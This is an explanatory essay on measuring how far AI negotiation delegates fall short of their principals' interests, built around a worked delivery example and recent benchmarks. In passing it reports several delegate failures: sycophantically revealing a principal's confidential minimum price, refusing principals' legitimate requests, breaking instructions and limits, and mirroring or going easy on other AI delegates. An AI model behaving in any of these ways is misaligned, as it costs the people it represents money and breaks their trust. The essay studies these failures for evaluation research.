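# Measuring how far AI delegates underserve their principals when they negotiate with each other

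## What it means for a delegate to underserve its principal

People and firms have begun using AI systems to negotiate for them, most of which run on the large language models behind chatbots. Walmart uses software from Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, and a tool called FishBargain haggles for individual sellers on the marketplace Xianyu, as Liang and Xu report in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026). When both sides use such systems, the AIs bargain with each other, and the people affected by the deal may see only its final terms. Researchers have started to measure whether those people could have gotten better terms.

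Economists and lawyers call it a principal-agent relationship when one party, such as a lawyer or an estate agent, acts for another. The principal is the person or firm whose interests are at stake. Since "agent" now covers almost any AI system that takes actions, "delegate" is a clearer word for one that negotiates on a principal's behalf. The counterpart is the other party in the negotiation, which may be another delegate, a human or a scripted program. Most AI products exist to help whoever is talking to them. Li and Shi argue in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) that this is the wrong objective for a delegate, because the party it is talking to often has interests that conflict with the principal's.

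A delegate underserves its principal when the principal gets a worse result than it could have had. Most of the difficulty is in working out what result the principal could have had, and a small example makes this easier.

### A buyer, a seller and a choice of delivery

A buyer values an item at 100 if it arrives slowly and at 130 if it arrives fast. Supplying it costs the seller 70 with slow delivery and 80 with fast. Without a deal, the buyer would gain 10 from another purchase, and the seller would gain 5 from another customer. Their delegates agree on slow delivery at a price of 85, so the buyer gains 15 (100 − 85) and the seller also gains 15 (85 − 70).

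A principal's alternative to agreement is what it gets if no deal is made. Negotiation textbooks usually call this the BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". Sebenius (2017), in *BATNAs in Negotiation*, describes it as the answer to "as compared to what?" He also corrects some common misreadings. Everyone has an alternative, even if it is terrible. It may be a negotiated deal with someone else, as it might be for this buyer, or further negotiation with the same counterpart.

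A principal's reservation value, the worst terms it should accept, depends on its alternative. Rowe's MIT teaching note, *More Terms in Negotiation*, puts it at the point where the alternative becomes preferable to continuing the negotiation. The buyer can gain 10 elsewhere, so it should pay at most 90 for slow delivery and 120 for fast. The seller should take no less than 75 for slow delivery and 85 for fast. The zone of possible agreement is the set of deals that leave both principals at least as well off as no deal. Here it includes slow delivery at any price from 75 to 90 and fast delivery at any price from 85 to 120. If the buyer could instead gain 30 elsewhere, it would pay at most 70 for slow delivery, which is below the seller's minimum of 75, so only fast delivery, at 85 to 100, would suit both.

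Surplus is how much more a party gets from a deal than from its alternative to agreement. If a deal is worth 15 to each side, a buyer whose alternative is worth 10 gets a surplus of 5, and a seller whose alternative is worth 5 gets a surplus of 10. The two sides get equal value from the deal, but the seller gets twice the surplus, so whether the deal is fair depends on which measure is used.

| Result | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain | Both together |
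|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Slow delivery at 85 | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Fast delivery at 105 | 25 | 25 | 50 |

The larger problem is in the last row. Fast delivery is worth 30 more to the buyer than slow delivery and costs the seller only 10 more, so fast delivery at 105 would leave each of them 10 better off than the deal they got. Any price between 95 and 115 for fast delivery would be better for both than slow delivery at 85. The Pareto frontier is the set of deals that can't be improved for one side without hurting the other. In this example it contains only fast delivery, at every price in the zone. An observer who looked only at the price would see no problem with the deal, because 85 is exactly halfway between the seller's cost and the buyer's valuation.

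### Worse than what?

The shortfall for one principal is the reference result minus the actual result. It is undefined without a reference, and several references are defensible.

The buyer gained 15, and whether the delegate underserved the buyer depends on the comparison. Compared with no deal, the delegate did its job, since the buyer is 5 better off. This comparison bears on whether the buyer should have signed. A competent delegate would have found fast delivery at 105, which would have given the buyer 10 more, and that difference bears on whether to get another delegate. If the buyer would have settled for slow delivery at 88 when bargaining in person, the delegate beat the buyer by 3, which bears on whether to delegate at all. The best feasible deal for the buyer was fast delivery at 85, which the seller should just barely accept. The buyer fell 30 short of it, which measures how much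 more there was to win.

Published studies use different standards to judge how well a delegate did. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, a May 2026 test in which AI systems bargain over prices and meeting times, compares each result with the best one for the principal within the zone of possible agreement. Liang and Xu use the outcome that fully rational bargainers would reach in a game-theoretic model. A delegate could score poorly by one standard and respectably by the other for the same negotiation.

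The most demanding reference, each principal's best feasible deal, can overstate what the principals lost together. The seller's best feasible deal is fast delivery at 120, a gain of 40, so the seller is 25 short. Adding the buyer's shortfall of 30 gives 55, but the two principals together lost only 20, the difference between 50 and 30. The sum is larger because they could never both have had their best deal. A shortfall against a principal's best feasible deal is therefore weak evidence that its delegate did anything wrong, because a good delegate on the other side would also produce one.

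### Why price alone cannot harm both principals

If the buyer's valuation is v, the seller's cost is c and the price is p, the buyer gains v − p and the seller gains p − c. Their combined gain is v − c, which doesn't depend on the price. With slow delivery, the combined gain is 30 whether the price is 76 or 89. Raising the price from 85 to 88 transfers 3 from the buyer to the seller.

Changing only the price of a deal cannot leave both the buyer and the seller worse off, because it moves surplus from one to the other without changing the total. If both principals did worse than they would have under another deal, their combined surplus must be smaller than under that deal. Harm to both must therefore show up as joint loss, meaning surplus that neither principal received. In *From Chats to Markets*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) make the same point about contracts with many terms, where price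 only redistributes surplus but terms that the two sides value differently, such as delivery speed or the length of a lease, can create it.

The argument assumes that a unit of money is worth the same to both sides, which is reasonable for a firm buying parts but less so for a tenant close to eviction. It also requires comparing both principals' outcomes with the same reference deal. If each principal compares the outcome with its own favourite price, even fast delivery at 105 seems to harm both, since the buyer is 20 short of its ideal and the seller 15 short, although nothing was wasted. Somebody gains from each bad price, but a firm whose delegate is weak on price can still lose in every deal it makes, with a different counterparty gaining each time.

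Haggling over price can still cause joint loss indirectly, by preventing or delaying a deal. If the two delegates had deadlocked, the principals would have fallen back on 10 and 5, and the joint loss would have been 35, well above the 20 they lost to slow delivery. The loss from delay is harder to measure. In Liang and Xu's experiments, where language models negotiated supply contracts with each other, the delegates agreed 98.9% of the time and their contracts captured 95.4% of the available value. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for the rational bargainers in the theoretical model. When each extra round carried a penalty, the share captured fell to 66.2%. The penalty was a number set in the prompt, and two AI systems can exchange offers in seconds, so this figure is best read as a stress test of slow bargaining.

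The joint loss in the example comes from a deal that misses the frontier, and such deals appear to be common. Liu and colleagues built a benchmark of 160 tasks, from food delivery to apartment rental, in which the same model played buyer and seller. Few negotiations ran out of time (between 0.6% and 8.2%, depending on the model), but the agreed contracts delivered on average only 57% to 67% of the largest joint gain available. Slow delivery at 85 falls within that range, with 30 out of a possible 50, or 60%.

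The gap between 95% in one study and around 60% in the other is what we would expect if delegates often miss good trades because they lack the information to recognize them. Liang and Xu told both delegates the payoff formulas and hid only the strength of the buyer's demand. In the study by Liu and colleagues, each delegate had private weights over several contract terms and was told to keep them confidential. The models and tasks also differed, so the comparison proves little by itself.

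### Four explanations for the same deal

Missing information is the first explanation to consider in the example. The buyer's delegate may not have known that speed costs the seller only 10, and the seller's delegate may not have known that speed is worth 30 to the buyer. Each would then have had only half of the information needed to see that speed is worth more to the buyer than it costs the seller. People are often in this position. Thompson and Hastie found in *Social perception in negotiation* that most negotiators begin by assuming that the other side's interests are completely opposed to their own. If the buyer never told its delegate that it cared about speed, the fault lies in the briefing, and a more skilled delegate could not have fixed it.

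However, information does not always lead negotiators to a better deal. *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making* (Thompson and Hrebec, 1996) reviewed 32 experiments with human negotiators in which both sides settled for a worse deal than another that was available. It noted that people sometimes do this even when they realise that their interests are compatible.

A delegate with every relevant fact may still lack the skill to turn those facts into a good deal. In Liang and Xu's study, all the delegates could work out their own profit from the prompt, and all were told to reject a contract that lost money. The weakest group of models still reached individually irrational deals, which leave a principal worse off than no deal, in 19.2% of negotiations. (In the example, slow delivery at 95 would be such a deal, because the buyer would gain 5 and give up 10.) The rate was 0.6%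 for the middle group and zero for the strongest models. Every group had the same information, so a lack of information cannot explain the difference.

A delegate can also underserve its principal by being soft toward everyone. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, argue that training an AI model to be open, agreeable and keen on consensus makes it a pleasant assistant but a poor delegate, one that volunteers private information and concedes at the first sign of resistance. In Li and Shi's example, a used-car seller wants 15,000 dollars, would accept 12,000, and tells the delegate to keep the minimum secret, but the delegate reveals it when the counterpart asks for the lowest acceptable price. Li and Shi trace such failures to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to defer to whoever is speaking.

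Softness varies between models and can change with training. Of the 13 models that Li and Shi tested, three failed in the opposite direction by refusing even legitimate requests from their own principals. When Hua and colleagues trained a small model on negotiation games, the share of its opening offers as a buyer that fell below its target price rose from 3% to 78%. Opening low is also a skill, and the difference between a delegate that cannot bargain hard and one that is disposed not to is less clear than it sounds.

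The harm from a delegate's softness depends on the form it takes. A delegate that gives way on price hands money to the other principal, and if both delegates do it, the concessions partly cancel. A delegate that accepts the first passable offer harms both principals, because it stops looking for terms that could benefit both, such as fast delivery. Microsoft's researchers report that in an earlier simulated marketplace, AI systems accepted the first proposal they received up to 93% of the time.

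The remaining explanation is mutual accommodation, in which two delegates that could have done better concede or stop searching because of each other, leaving a principal worse off. In the example, each delegate might have gone on to ask about delivery if it had faced a stubborn human or a scripted program. Instead, each made a concession, and they met in the middle and stopped. Mutual accommodation doesn't require a secret understanding or an intent to spare the other delegate. It differs from general softness because a soft delegate would have struck the same kind of bargain with anybody.

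Direct evidence for mutual accommodation is scarce. The closest is *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025), which studied more than 2,500 conversations between AI systems in 66 configurations. The systems sometimes dropped their assigned roles and mirrored their partners, in up to 70% of conversations for some models and domains and in 32.8% for advanced reasoning models. The effect appeared in longer conversations, from about seven turns on, and the paper argues that tests of a single system could not have predicted it. This shows that a failure can depend on which systems are talking to each other. It doesn't show mutual accommodation, because a delegate can keep to its role and still stop looking for a better deal.

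More than one of these explanations can apply at once. A delegate may lack information because it never asked for it, and it may not have asked because the other side's first offer was friendly. It is still important to distinguish the explanations because they call for different fixes. A fuller briefing helps when a delegate lacks information, but it doesn't stop two delegates from going easy on each other.

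### What a closed deal and a happy user leave open

All four explanations end with a signed contract for slow delivery at 85, so a deal rate, the share of negotiations that end in agreement, would count each as a success. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models against a simulated counterpart and found that the leading ones closed nearly every possible deal but differed considerably in the surplus they won. In Microsoft's price negotiations, the deals also almost always closed, but the buyer typically got almost none of the available surplus.

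A delegate with a higher deal rate can even serve its principal worse than one with a lower rate. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) compared simple scripted delegates in consumer disputes and sales. One that accepted the first offer always reached agreement, but 99% of the time the terms were worse than its principal's limit. A careful one agreed in only 82% of cases and did right by its principal in 92%, partly because walking away was the right course in a tenth of the scenarios. Among 17 language models, 48% of the agreements broke at least one duty to the principal, such as keeping its limit secret or staying within its instructions. Models that closed more deals also tended to be more faithful. The deal rate is therefore a tolerable way to rank models, but it doesn't show whether any individual agreement served the principal.

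Asking principals whether they are satisfied reveals little about whether they were underserved, because they see the deal they got and perhaps their alternative, but not the deals that nobody proposed. The buyer in the example got 15, against 10 elsewhere, and so has good reason to be pleased. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a trial market among the company's employees, people with a weaker delegate got worse prices but rated the fairness of their deals about the same as everyone else did (4.06 against 4.05 on a seven-point scale).

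Scoring the surplus is a clear improvement on both, but it does not identify the cause either. Microsoft found that models that behaved quite differently got similarly poor prices. GPT-4.1 neither gathered information nor pushed back in 95% of its price negotiations, while three other models bargained diligently in about 90% of theirs and still gained little. Zhang and colleagues add that when the counterpart is another language model, the result depends on both the delegate's competence and the behaviour of a partner whose preferences and strategy are unspecified. An evaluator given only a contract for slow delivery at 85 could not tell whether the buyer's delegate failed to ask about speed or the seller's delegate failed to offer it.

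## Establishing what each principal wants and could get elsewhere

The scores in the delivery example depend on what each kind of delivery is worth to the buyer and on what the buyer could get elsewhere. The example supplied those numbers. An evaluator can likewise assign them to an imaginary principal, or try to elicit them from a real one.

### Assigned values

In most negotiation benchmarks, researchers write the principal's values into the delegate's prompt and use the same numbers for scoring. Unlike most, Liu also simulates the principal, using a program that answers by fixed rules. The delegate receives a reservation value that it must never go below and a higher threshold at which it may accept without asking. It must consult the principal about offers between the two. In 30% of situations, the program raises the reservation value at the third turn, and the delegate fails its principal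 if it then signs a deal acceptable only under the old limit.

When researchers assign a principal's values, the evaluator knows exactly what the principal wanted, so a poor score can't come from the evaluator misunderstanding it. Researchers can also repeat the same negotiation many times, changing only one thing. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), for example, matched runs differ only in a card that lists what each delegate knows.

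A delegate that does well with a payoff table in its prompt has shown that it can pursue stated numbers, but not that it would have found out that the buyer cared about speed, because nobody had to explain anything to it. The experimenter's choice of numbers also determines how much the principals can lose. If fast delivery were worth only 12 more to the buyer instead of 30, the two principals would together lose 2 from slow delivery instead of 20, and the same delegates would look nearly perfect.

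### Values elicited from people

Real principals have to express their wishes in a form that an evaluator can score. *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* (2025) distinguishes value queries, which ask what a particular contract is worth, from comparison queries, which ask only which of two contracts is better.

An evaluator can use comparisons to estimate a number that the principal couldn't have stated. Suppose the evaluator offers a buyer a choice between slow delivery at 85 and fast delivery at 110. The buyer takes fast delivery, so speed must be worth more than the extra 25. When the price of fast delivery rises to 120, the buyer switches to slow, so speed is worth less than 35. At 115 the buyer can't decide, which puts the value of speed at about 30.

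*Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) uses each answer to design the next question, and explicitly assumes that the person has one true value function and never answers wrongly. But answers can be noisy, especially when the two options are nearly equal in value, as *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) points out, and those close comparisons are the ones needed to estimate a person's values precisely. The same paper proves that the number of questions must grow at least in proportion to the number of dimensions on which the options differ, so a contract with ten terms needs far more questions than a choice of delivery speed.

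In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) tested how well an AI delegate can learn people's preferences from their own descriptions. Each of 267 American adults chose between lotteries in 13 pairs and then wrote instructions for an AI that would make similar choices on their behalf. The researchers gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 the participant's choices and another copy the written instructions, and had both predict the participant's decisions in 13 new pairs. The copy with the choices was right 74% of the time and the copy with the instructions 71%, and just two observed choices were enough to match the accuracy of the instructions.

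The problem was largely how participants wrote their instructions. When an AI wrote the instructions after facing the same lotteries, they worked about as well as the choices did. Participants who could hand over either their choices or their instructions also picked the better option no more often than chance. Lotteries with stated odds are simpler than most negotiations, so people may find it even harder to instruct a delegate to negotiate a supply contract.

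Some of the missing accuracy may be impossible to recover. Both methods were worse at predicting participants whose choices departed more often from the standard theory of rational choice under risk. *Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that AI systems should help people construct preferences as well as elicit them. If the buyer had never thought about speed until someone asked, the interview partly created its valuation of 130, and an evaluator has to decide whether to score the delegate against the buyer's views from before or after the interview.

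Elicited values bring the evaluation closer to the principal's real interest, but they make the benchmark uncertain, so an apparent shortfall may be due to a mistake in the elicitation.

### Project Swap

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) is the most relevant experiment with real principals. Anthropic published it in September as a more controlled sequel to its Project Deal, which had used an intake interview to set each person's items, asking prices and negotiating style. For Project Swap, employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. A delegate running on Claude then negotiated trades for each employee with the other delegates on an open trading floor. The goal was for everyone to go home with a summer read they would enjoy.

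Participants also ranked ten books according to their interests, which gave the researchers a measure of each person's preferences separate from the conversation. Ten books form 45 pairs, and on average the delegate and its principal preferred the same book in 61% of them, or about 27. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat, and it may be, but random guessing would have produced 50% agreement, or 22 to 23 pairs.

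Suppose two delegates agree to swap books because each believes its principal would prefer the other's, and each belief has an independent 61% chance of being right. Both principals would be better off in about 37% of such swaps, and both would be worse off in about 15%. The real figures are probably better, because a delegate is less likely to be wrong about books it places far apart. Even so, two delegates can harm both principals while bargaining competently and in good faith, and an observer who saw only the outcome might suspect them of accommodating each other.

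Anthropic concluded that the delegates traded well, and that the market fell short mostly because the delegates lacked information about their participants. A separate ranking by the principals makes such a conclusion testable, because an evaluator can score the same trades both by what the delegates believed their principals wanted and by what the principals actually ranked. If the trades are close to the best available by the first measure but well below it by the second, the shortfall came from the delegates' mistaken beliefs rather than from poor trading.

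This division isn't exact. The organisers kept the chat short, but Claude's questions determined how much it learned in that time, so a delegate that asks poor questions is responsible for some of what it doesn't know. A ranking also shows only the order of preferences. Someone may be almost indifferent between their first and second choices and dislike the third, but a count of correct pairs gives both gaps equal weight.

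The researchers then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected a delegate's outcomes more than the instructions did. That makes it harder to blame a weak result on the prompt, although the comparison depends on which instructions the researchers tried. The result is also compatible with the finding about information, because a better model can win more for a principal even if most of the remaining loss comes from not knowing what the principal likes.

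### From an outside offer to a reservation value

To determine which deals a principal should refuse, the evaluator needs to know both how the principal ranks the possible deals and what the principal could get without an agreement. The best evidence of that alternative is usually a concrete outside offer.

Suppose the item is worth 100 to the buyer with slow delivery and 130 with fast delivery. A second seller offers it with slow delivery for 86 plus 4 for shipping, which would leave the buyer a gain of 10. The buyer's reservation value for each version of the deal is the price that leaves the same gain, which is 90 for slow delivery and 120 for fast. If the delegate used the rival's price of 86 as its limit for both, it would turn down fast delivery at 105, even though that deal is worth 15 more to the buyer than the outside offer.

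An offer that might fall through is worth less. If there is a 50% chance that the second seller will already have sold the item, leaving the buyer with nothing, the alternative is worth 5 on average and the limits rise to 95 and 125. A cautious buyer would pay slightly more than these limits to avoid the gamble.

Now suppose the evaluator records the buyer's alternative as 0 instead of 10. This could easily happen if nobody asked about other sellers and the evaluator assumed that no deal meant no gain. The delegates still agree on slow delivery at 85.

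| | Alternative of 10 (correct) | Alternative of 0 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Most the buyer should pay for slow delivery | 90 | 100 |
| Most the buyer should pay for fast delivery | 120 | 130 |
| Buyer's surplus | 5 | 15 |
| Share of the buyer's largest possible surplus | 14% | 33% |
| Buyer's shortfall from its best feasible deal | 30 | 30 |
| Seller's shortfall from its best feasible deal | 25 | 35 |
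| Buyer's shortfall from an equal split of the surplus | 12.5 | 7.5 |

The error triples the buyer's surplus and more than doubles its share of what was available, although the deal is the same. It also makes the seller's delegate look worse, because the seller's best feasible deal depends on how much the buyer would pay. The buyer's shortfall from its best deal stays at 30, because that deal (fast delivery at 85) depends only on the seller's limit. The reference in the last row is fast delivery at the price that gives both sides equal surplus, and the error raises that price from 102.5 to 107.5.

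Liu scores surplus as (v − r)/(v* − r), where v is the value of the deal to the principal, r is the reservation value and v* is the best value that a faithful delegate could have reached. Expressed as gains, the buyer's figures are v = 15, r = 10 and v* = 45. Setting r too low raises the score of every deal except the best one, and setting it too high lowers it. Both errors distort the scores of poor deals most. With r at 20, the same contract would score −0.2, and the evaluator would wrongly record it as individually irrational.

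Within a single scenario, a wrong r doesn't change which of two deals scores higher, but it can reverse the ranking of a deal and no deal. Slow delivery at 95 gains the buyer only 5, which is individually irrational, so a good delegate would walk away. If the buyer's alternative is wrongly recorded as 0, a delegate that signs this deal scores 0.11 and one that walks away scores 0.

If the delegate received the same wrong figure for the alternative, it may sign that contract in good faith, and the evaluation will record a modest success. Evaluators can catch such errors only by checking the alternative separately from the delegate's briefing. If its value remains uncertain, they can report a range. If the buyer's outside option is worth between 5 and 15, its delegate captured between 25% of the available surplus (at 5) and none (at 15).

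### The mandate and the interest behind it

A delegate's mandate is what its principal told it to do, which may differ from what the principal wants. Ellis and Huang give the example of a traveller who asks an AI to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets an extremely long layover. The AI followed the instruction, but the traveller might have paid more to avoid the layover.

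The buyer could have made the same mistake by asking for the item "as cheaply as possible". Slow delivery at 85 fits that request better than fast delivery at 105, even though the fast delivery would leave the buyer 10 better off. A delegate that followed the request perfectly would have got slow delivery at 75, the seller's minimum, for a gain of 25. The best deal with fast delivery would have given the buyer a gain of 45.

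It therefore makes sense to score the result twice, once against the mandate to see whether the delegate did what the principal asked, and once against the principal's interest to see whether the principal did well. A delegate that scores high on the first and low on the second was badly briefed, or failed to question its briefing. How much blame it deserves depends partly on whether it could ask the principal questions. Liu's delegates can consult their principal during the negotiation, whereas the AI in Ellis and Huang's experiment had only a fixed set of instructions. Even when the mandate and the principal's interest diverge, a delegate isn't entitled to ignore a spending limit because it believes the principal would be pleased.

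### Principals who want to be generous

Some principals don't want the best price they could get. A firm may need its supplier to stay in business, and someone selling a sofa to a friend may prefer to charge less than the friend would pay. A concession that serves such a wish doesn't harm the principal, so the evaluator has to include the wish in the value function, the rule for calculating how much each possible deal is worth to the principal.

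A simple way to model a generous buyer is to add a fraction w of the seller's gain to the buyer's own. If w is one half, paying 3 more costs the buyer 3 and gives back only 1.5 in satisfaction, so the buyer is still worse off. For any w below 1, this buyer still prefers the lowest price the seller will accept. Many generous people presumably want something else, such as making sure the other side does reasonably well.

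That wish needs a different rule. Suppose the buyer expects to need this seller again, and values the relationship at 8 if the seller gains at least 20 from the deal. Slow delivery at 85 gives the seller only 15, so the buyer gets 15 with no added value from the relationship. At 90 the seller gains 20, and the buyer gets 10 plus 8, or 18. Conceding 5 on price therefore leaves the buyer 3 better off. The buyer's reservation value changes too, because the buyer should now be willing to pay up to 98 for slow delivery.

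A buyer's concern for the seller can justify paying a higher price, but it can't justify choosing slow delivery. Fast delivery at 105 would have given each side 10 more, so a buyer who cares about the seller has even more reason to want it.

Evaluators who add such wishes after seeing the deal can clear any delegate of conceding too much on price. If they set w to 1, the buyer doesn't care about the price at all, so no price concession counts as harmful. Principals can also revise their own wishes after the deal. A buyer who has overpaid may sincerely but wrongly remember having wanted to be kind.

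Before the negotiation, the evaluator should ask the buyer how much they would give up to keep the seller content. The evaluator should then apply the same value function to every delegate compared, and report the purely financial score next to the resulting score. Ellis and Huang took a similar precaution by not telling participants that their later choices would serve as the benchmark, so that nobody would choose merely to match their earlier instructions. If a principal mentions a new wish only after seeing the contract, the evaluator can include it in the next negotiation and leave the current score unchanged.

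## Scoring one principal's result and the conduct behind it

An evaluator can score a result from what each deal is worth to the principal and what the principal could get elsewhere (the reservation value). Liu's score divides the principal's surplus by the largest surplus a faithful delegate could have won. It is 1 for the best attainable deal, 0 for a deal worth the reservation value, and negative for a deal worth less than that.

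### What to divide by

The buyer who got slow delivery at 85 received 14% of the attainable surplus, or 5 out of 35. If the evaluator treats slow delivery as fixed, the attainable surplus is 15, at the best possible price of 75, and the buyer's share is 33%.

The 33% measures how well the delegate haggled once both sides had settled on slow delivery, while the 14% measures how well the buyer did in the whole negotiation, in which nobody brought up speed. The figures differ because slow delivery gave the two sides a surplus of 15 out of a possible 35, or 43%, and the buyer got a third of that. In a negotiation about price alone, they would be identical. An evaluator deciding whether a delegate needs to bargain harder over price should use the 33%, and a buyer wondering how much more they could have won should use the 14%.

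Dividing by the price itself makes losses look much smaller. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine language models bargain in pairs over real cars, electronics and property. Both sides knew the list price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. Weaker models buying from DeepSeek-R1 paid 1.1% to 2.1% more than DeepSeek-R1 paid when buying from itself. Weaker models selling to DeepSeek-R1 took in 7% to 14% less.

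A discount measured as a percentage of the list price doesn't show how much of the available surplus the buyer got. A Toyota Camry in the data set has a list price of $26,995 and an estimated wholesale cost of $21,596, so a buyer who could pay the list price has $5,399 to bargain over. With DeepSeek-R1 as the seller, DeepSeek-R1 got an average discount of 6.1% as the buyer and GPT-3.5 got 3.0%. On the Camry those discounts would be worth about $1,650 and $810, or 31% and 15% of the $5,399. The buyer represented by GPT-3.5 would pay only 3% more for the car but keep about half as much surplus.

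The effect on sellers is larger still. When GPT-3.5 sold to DeepSeek-R1, the average discount was 17.4%. On the Camry, a discount of that size instead of 6.1% would cut the seller's revenue by 12% but its profit by about 80%, from 3,750 dollars to 715.

### Deals that never closed

These loss estimates come from 39 cases that every pairing of models managed to close. That makes the comparison fairer, but it leaves out any loss from failing to agree. Suppose an evaluator takes all the negotiations in which an acceptable deal existed and scores each failure to agree as 0. Then:

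overall share = agreement rate × average share among closed deals

Zhang and colleagues likewise separate the deal rate from the surplus won. An evaluator who measures surplus only on closed deals will reward a delegate for giving up on difficult negotiations.

Suppose the buyer meets many sellers, whose minimum prices for fast delivery are spread evenly between 85 and 120. The buyer would pay up to 120. The delegate makes each seller one offer. If the seller refuses, the delegate leaves and the buyer gets no surplus.

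| Offer | Sellers who accept | Surplus per closed deal | Surplus per negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92 | 20% | 28 | 5.6 |
| 102.5 | 50% | 17.5 | 8.75 |
| 113 | 80% | 7 | 5.6 |

Offers of 92 and 113 serve the buyer equally well over many negotiations. Yet the buyer's surplus per closed deal is four times as high at 92, while the agreement rate is four times as high at 113. The best offer of the three, 102.5, ranks second on both measures. The surplus per closed deal keeps rising as the offer falls toward 85, even though almost no seller accepts an offer just above 85.

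Zhu and colleagues found both kinds of delegate among their sellers. GPT-4o-mini made the highest margin per sale but closed too few sales, while GPT-3.5 and two Qwen models closed more sales at thin margins. GPT-4.1 balanced margin against number of sales and earned 13 times as much in total as GPT-3.5. But that total combines electronics and property sales in dollars, so a few expensive sales could account for much of it.

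Closing fewer deals can also be an improvement. Hua and colleagues trained a small model on a version of Microsoft's meeting-scheduling task, in which both the worst available time and no meeting at all score 0. The model booked a meeting in 74% of cases, against 92% for a comparison model trained only on price bargaining. But it booked the principal's favourite time in 38% of cases, against 16% for the comparison model, and scored 0 in 35%, against 63%. Subtracting the cases with no meeting from those that scored 0 shows that it booked the worst time in 9% of all cases, against 55% for the comparison model.

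The largest test of bargaining over many deals is *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a business simulation from Alibaba. Each of 18 models received 100,000 yuan to run online shops for a simulated year. The models had to haggle for all their stock with suppliers whose prices and concessions followed a fixed program. The bargaining score is how far a model lowered the price from the market price toward the supplier's hidden minimum, as a share of that distance, averaged over closed deals with honest suppliers.

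Claude Opus 4.7 had the best bargaining score, 0.81, but finished eighth in wealth with 259,000 yuan. GPT-5.6 Sol came seventh in bargaining with 0.67 and first in wealth with 1.43 million yuan. Wealth also depends on what a shop stocks and how it prices its goods, so these rankings don't show that Opus 4.7 drove too hard a bargain. The bargaining score also isn't weighted by order size, so a saving on one unit counts as much as the same saving on a thousand.

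Fan and colleagues point out that the firmness that wins a good price also causes deadlock. Their agreement rate barely reflects this, because only 73 of 12,060 concluded negotiations with honest suppliers ended without a deal. But the models abandoned 10.9% of the negotiations they opened, and neither score counts these. If they abandoned negotiations with honest suppliers at the same rate, counting those as failures would lower the agreement rate from over 99% to about 89%.

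That correction would be too harsh, because about a quarter of the suppliers were frauds and dropping the conversation was often the right response. Opus 4.7 turned only 4% of its approaches to fraudulent suppliers into orders, compared with 32% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A shop can also abandon one honest supplier and buy the same goods from another. Scoring the whole purchase therefore makes more sense than scoring each conversation when a principal has several possible partners.

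### Losses that an average conceals

Microsoft and Hua et al. score a price above the buyer's limit as 0, the same as no deal. Under that rule, slow delivery at 95 would score 0, although the buyer's true share is −14%. Liu keeps the negative values. In Liu's benchmark, a scripted delegate that accepts every first offer averages −1.48, so its principals lose about one and a half times what a good delegate could have won for them. Scoring its losses as 0 would make it look no worse than a delegate that never makes a deal.

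Evaluators should therefore count individually irrational deals separately. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, buyers exceeded their budget in 0.4% to 11.8% of negotiations, depending on the model, and sellers went below cost in 0.3% to 7.9%. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model now well out of date, had the highest rate in both roles.

In a fifth of those negotiations, the buyer's budget was 20% below the seller's cost, so any agreement had to harm at least one side. There was no surplus to divide, so a share is meaningless. The useful measure is how often a delegate agrees anyway, and Qwen2.5-7B sold below cost in almost 18.5% of these cases. Evaluators should leave such cases out of the agreement rate, or delegates will be penalized for rightly walking away. Such cases can also make a bad delegate look better than it is. Liu's "hardball" script never concedes, and the counterpart walked out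 on it in 97% of scenarios. The script still counted as successful in 13% of scenarios, mostly because no acceptable deal existed in them.

A budget is also a poor substitute for a reservation value. Zhu and colleagues gave some buyers a budget 20% above the list price, and several models paid more than the list price, often after the seller asked what they could spend. Those purchases stayed within budget, but the buyers overpaid because they could have bought at the list price. Larger budgets also made delegates less persistent, and the average discount was almost 9 percentage points lower with the largest budget than with the smallest.

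A share also omits the effect of delay. An evaluator can account for it by reducing the surplus by a fixed percentage for each round after the first. At 10% a round, a surplus of 35 agreed in round three is worth about 28, which is less than a surplus of 30 agreed at once. At 5%, it is worth almost 32, which is more. Unless the principal has said how much delay reduces a deal's value, it is safer to report the number of rounds next to the share. In E-Commerce Bench, the simulation itself accounts for delay, because each message to suppliers takes 30 minutes of a ten-hour working day.

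### SocialReasoning-Bench

Microsoft's SocialReasoning-Bench scores both the result and the conduct that led to it. In its price task, a delegate buys one product from a seller. The opening price is always above the buyer's limit, but every case has an acceptable deal. In its calendar task, a delegate receives a meeting request that clashes with its principal's existing plans. The delegate knows how much its principal likes each time slot, and the requester has the opposite preferences. At least three slots are free on both calendars.

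Outcome optimality is Microsoft's name for the share of the available value that the principal received. In the calendar task, a score of 0 means the principal got their least preferred free slot. A principal might prefer no meeting to a meeting at that hour, but the score doesn't include the value of having no meeting.

Due diligence is the fraction of decisions on which the delegate did what a fixed "reasonable agent" program would have done in the same situation. The program gathers the relevant information, opens with a position that favours its principal, and concedes only when better options have run out. Microsoft added this measure because a delegate that accepts the first offer can still get a good result if the offer happens to be good.

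Microsoft tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash as delegates. The counterpart was always Gemini 3 Flash, so that any difference in scores would come from the delegates. The counterpart made the first proposal, and a negotiation could last up to ten rounds. Microsoft tested each delegate with a basic prompt, which described only its role and tools, and separately with a defensive prompt, which also told it to consult every source and push for the best possible outcome.

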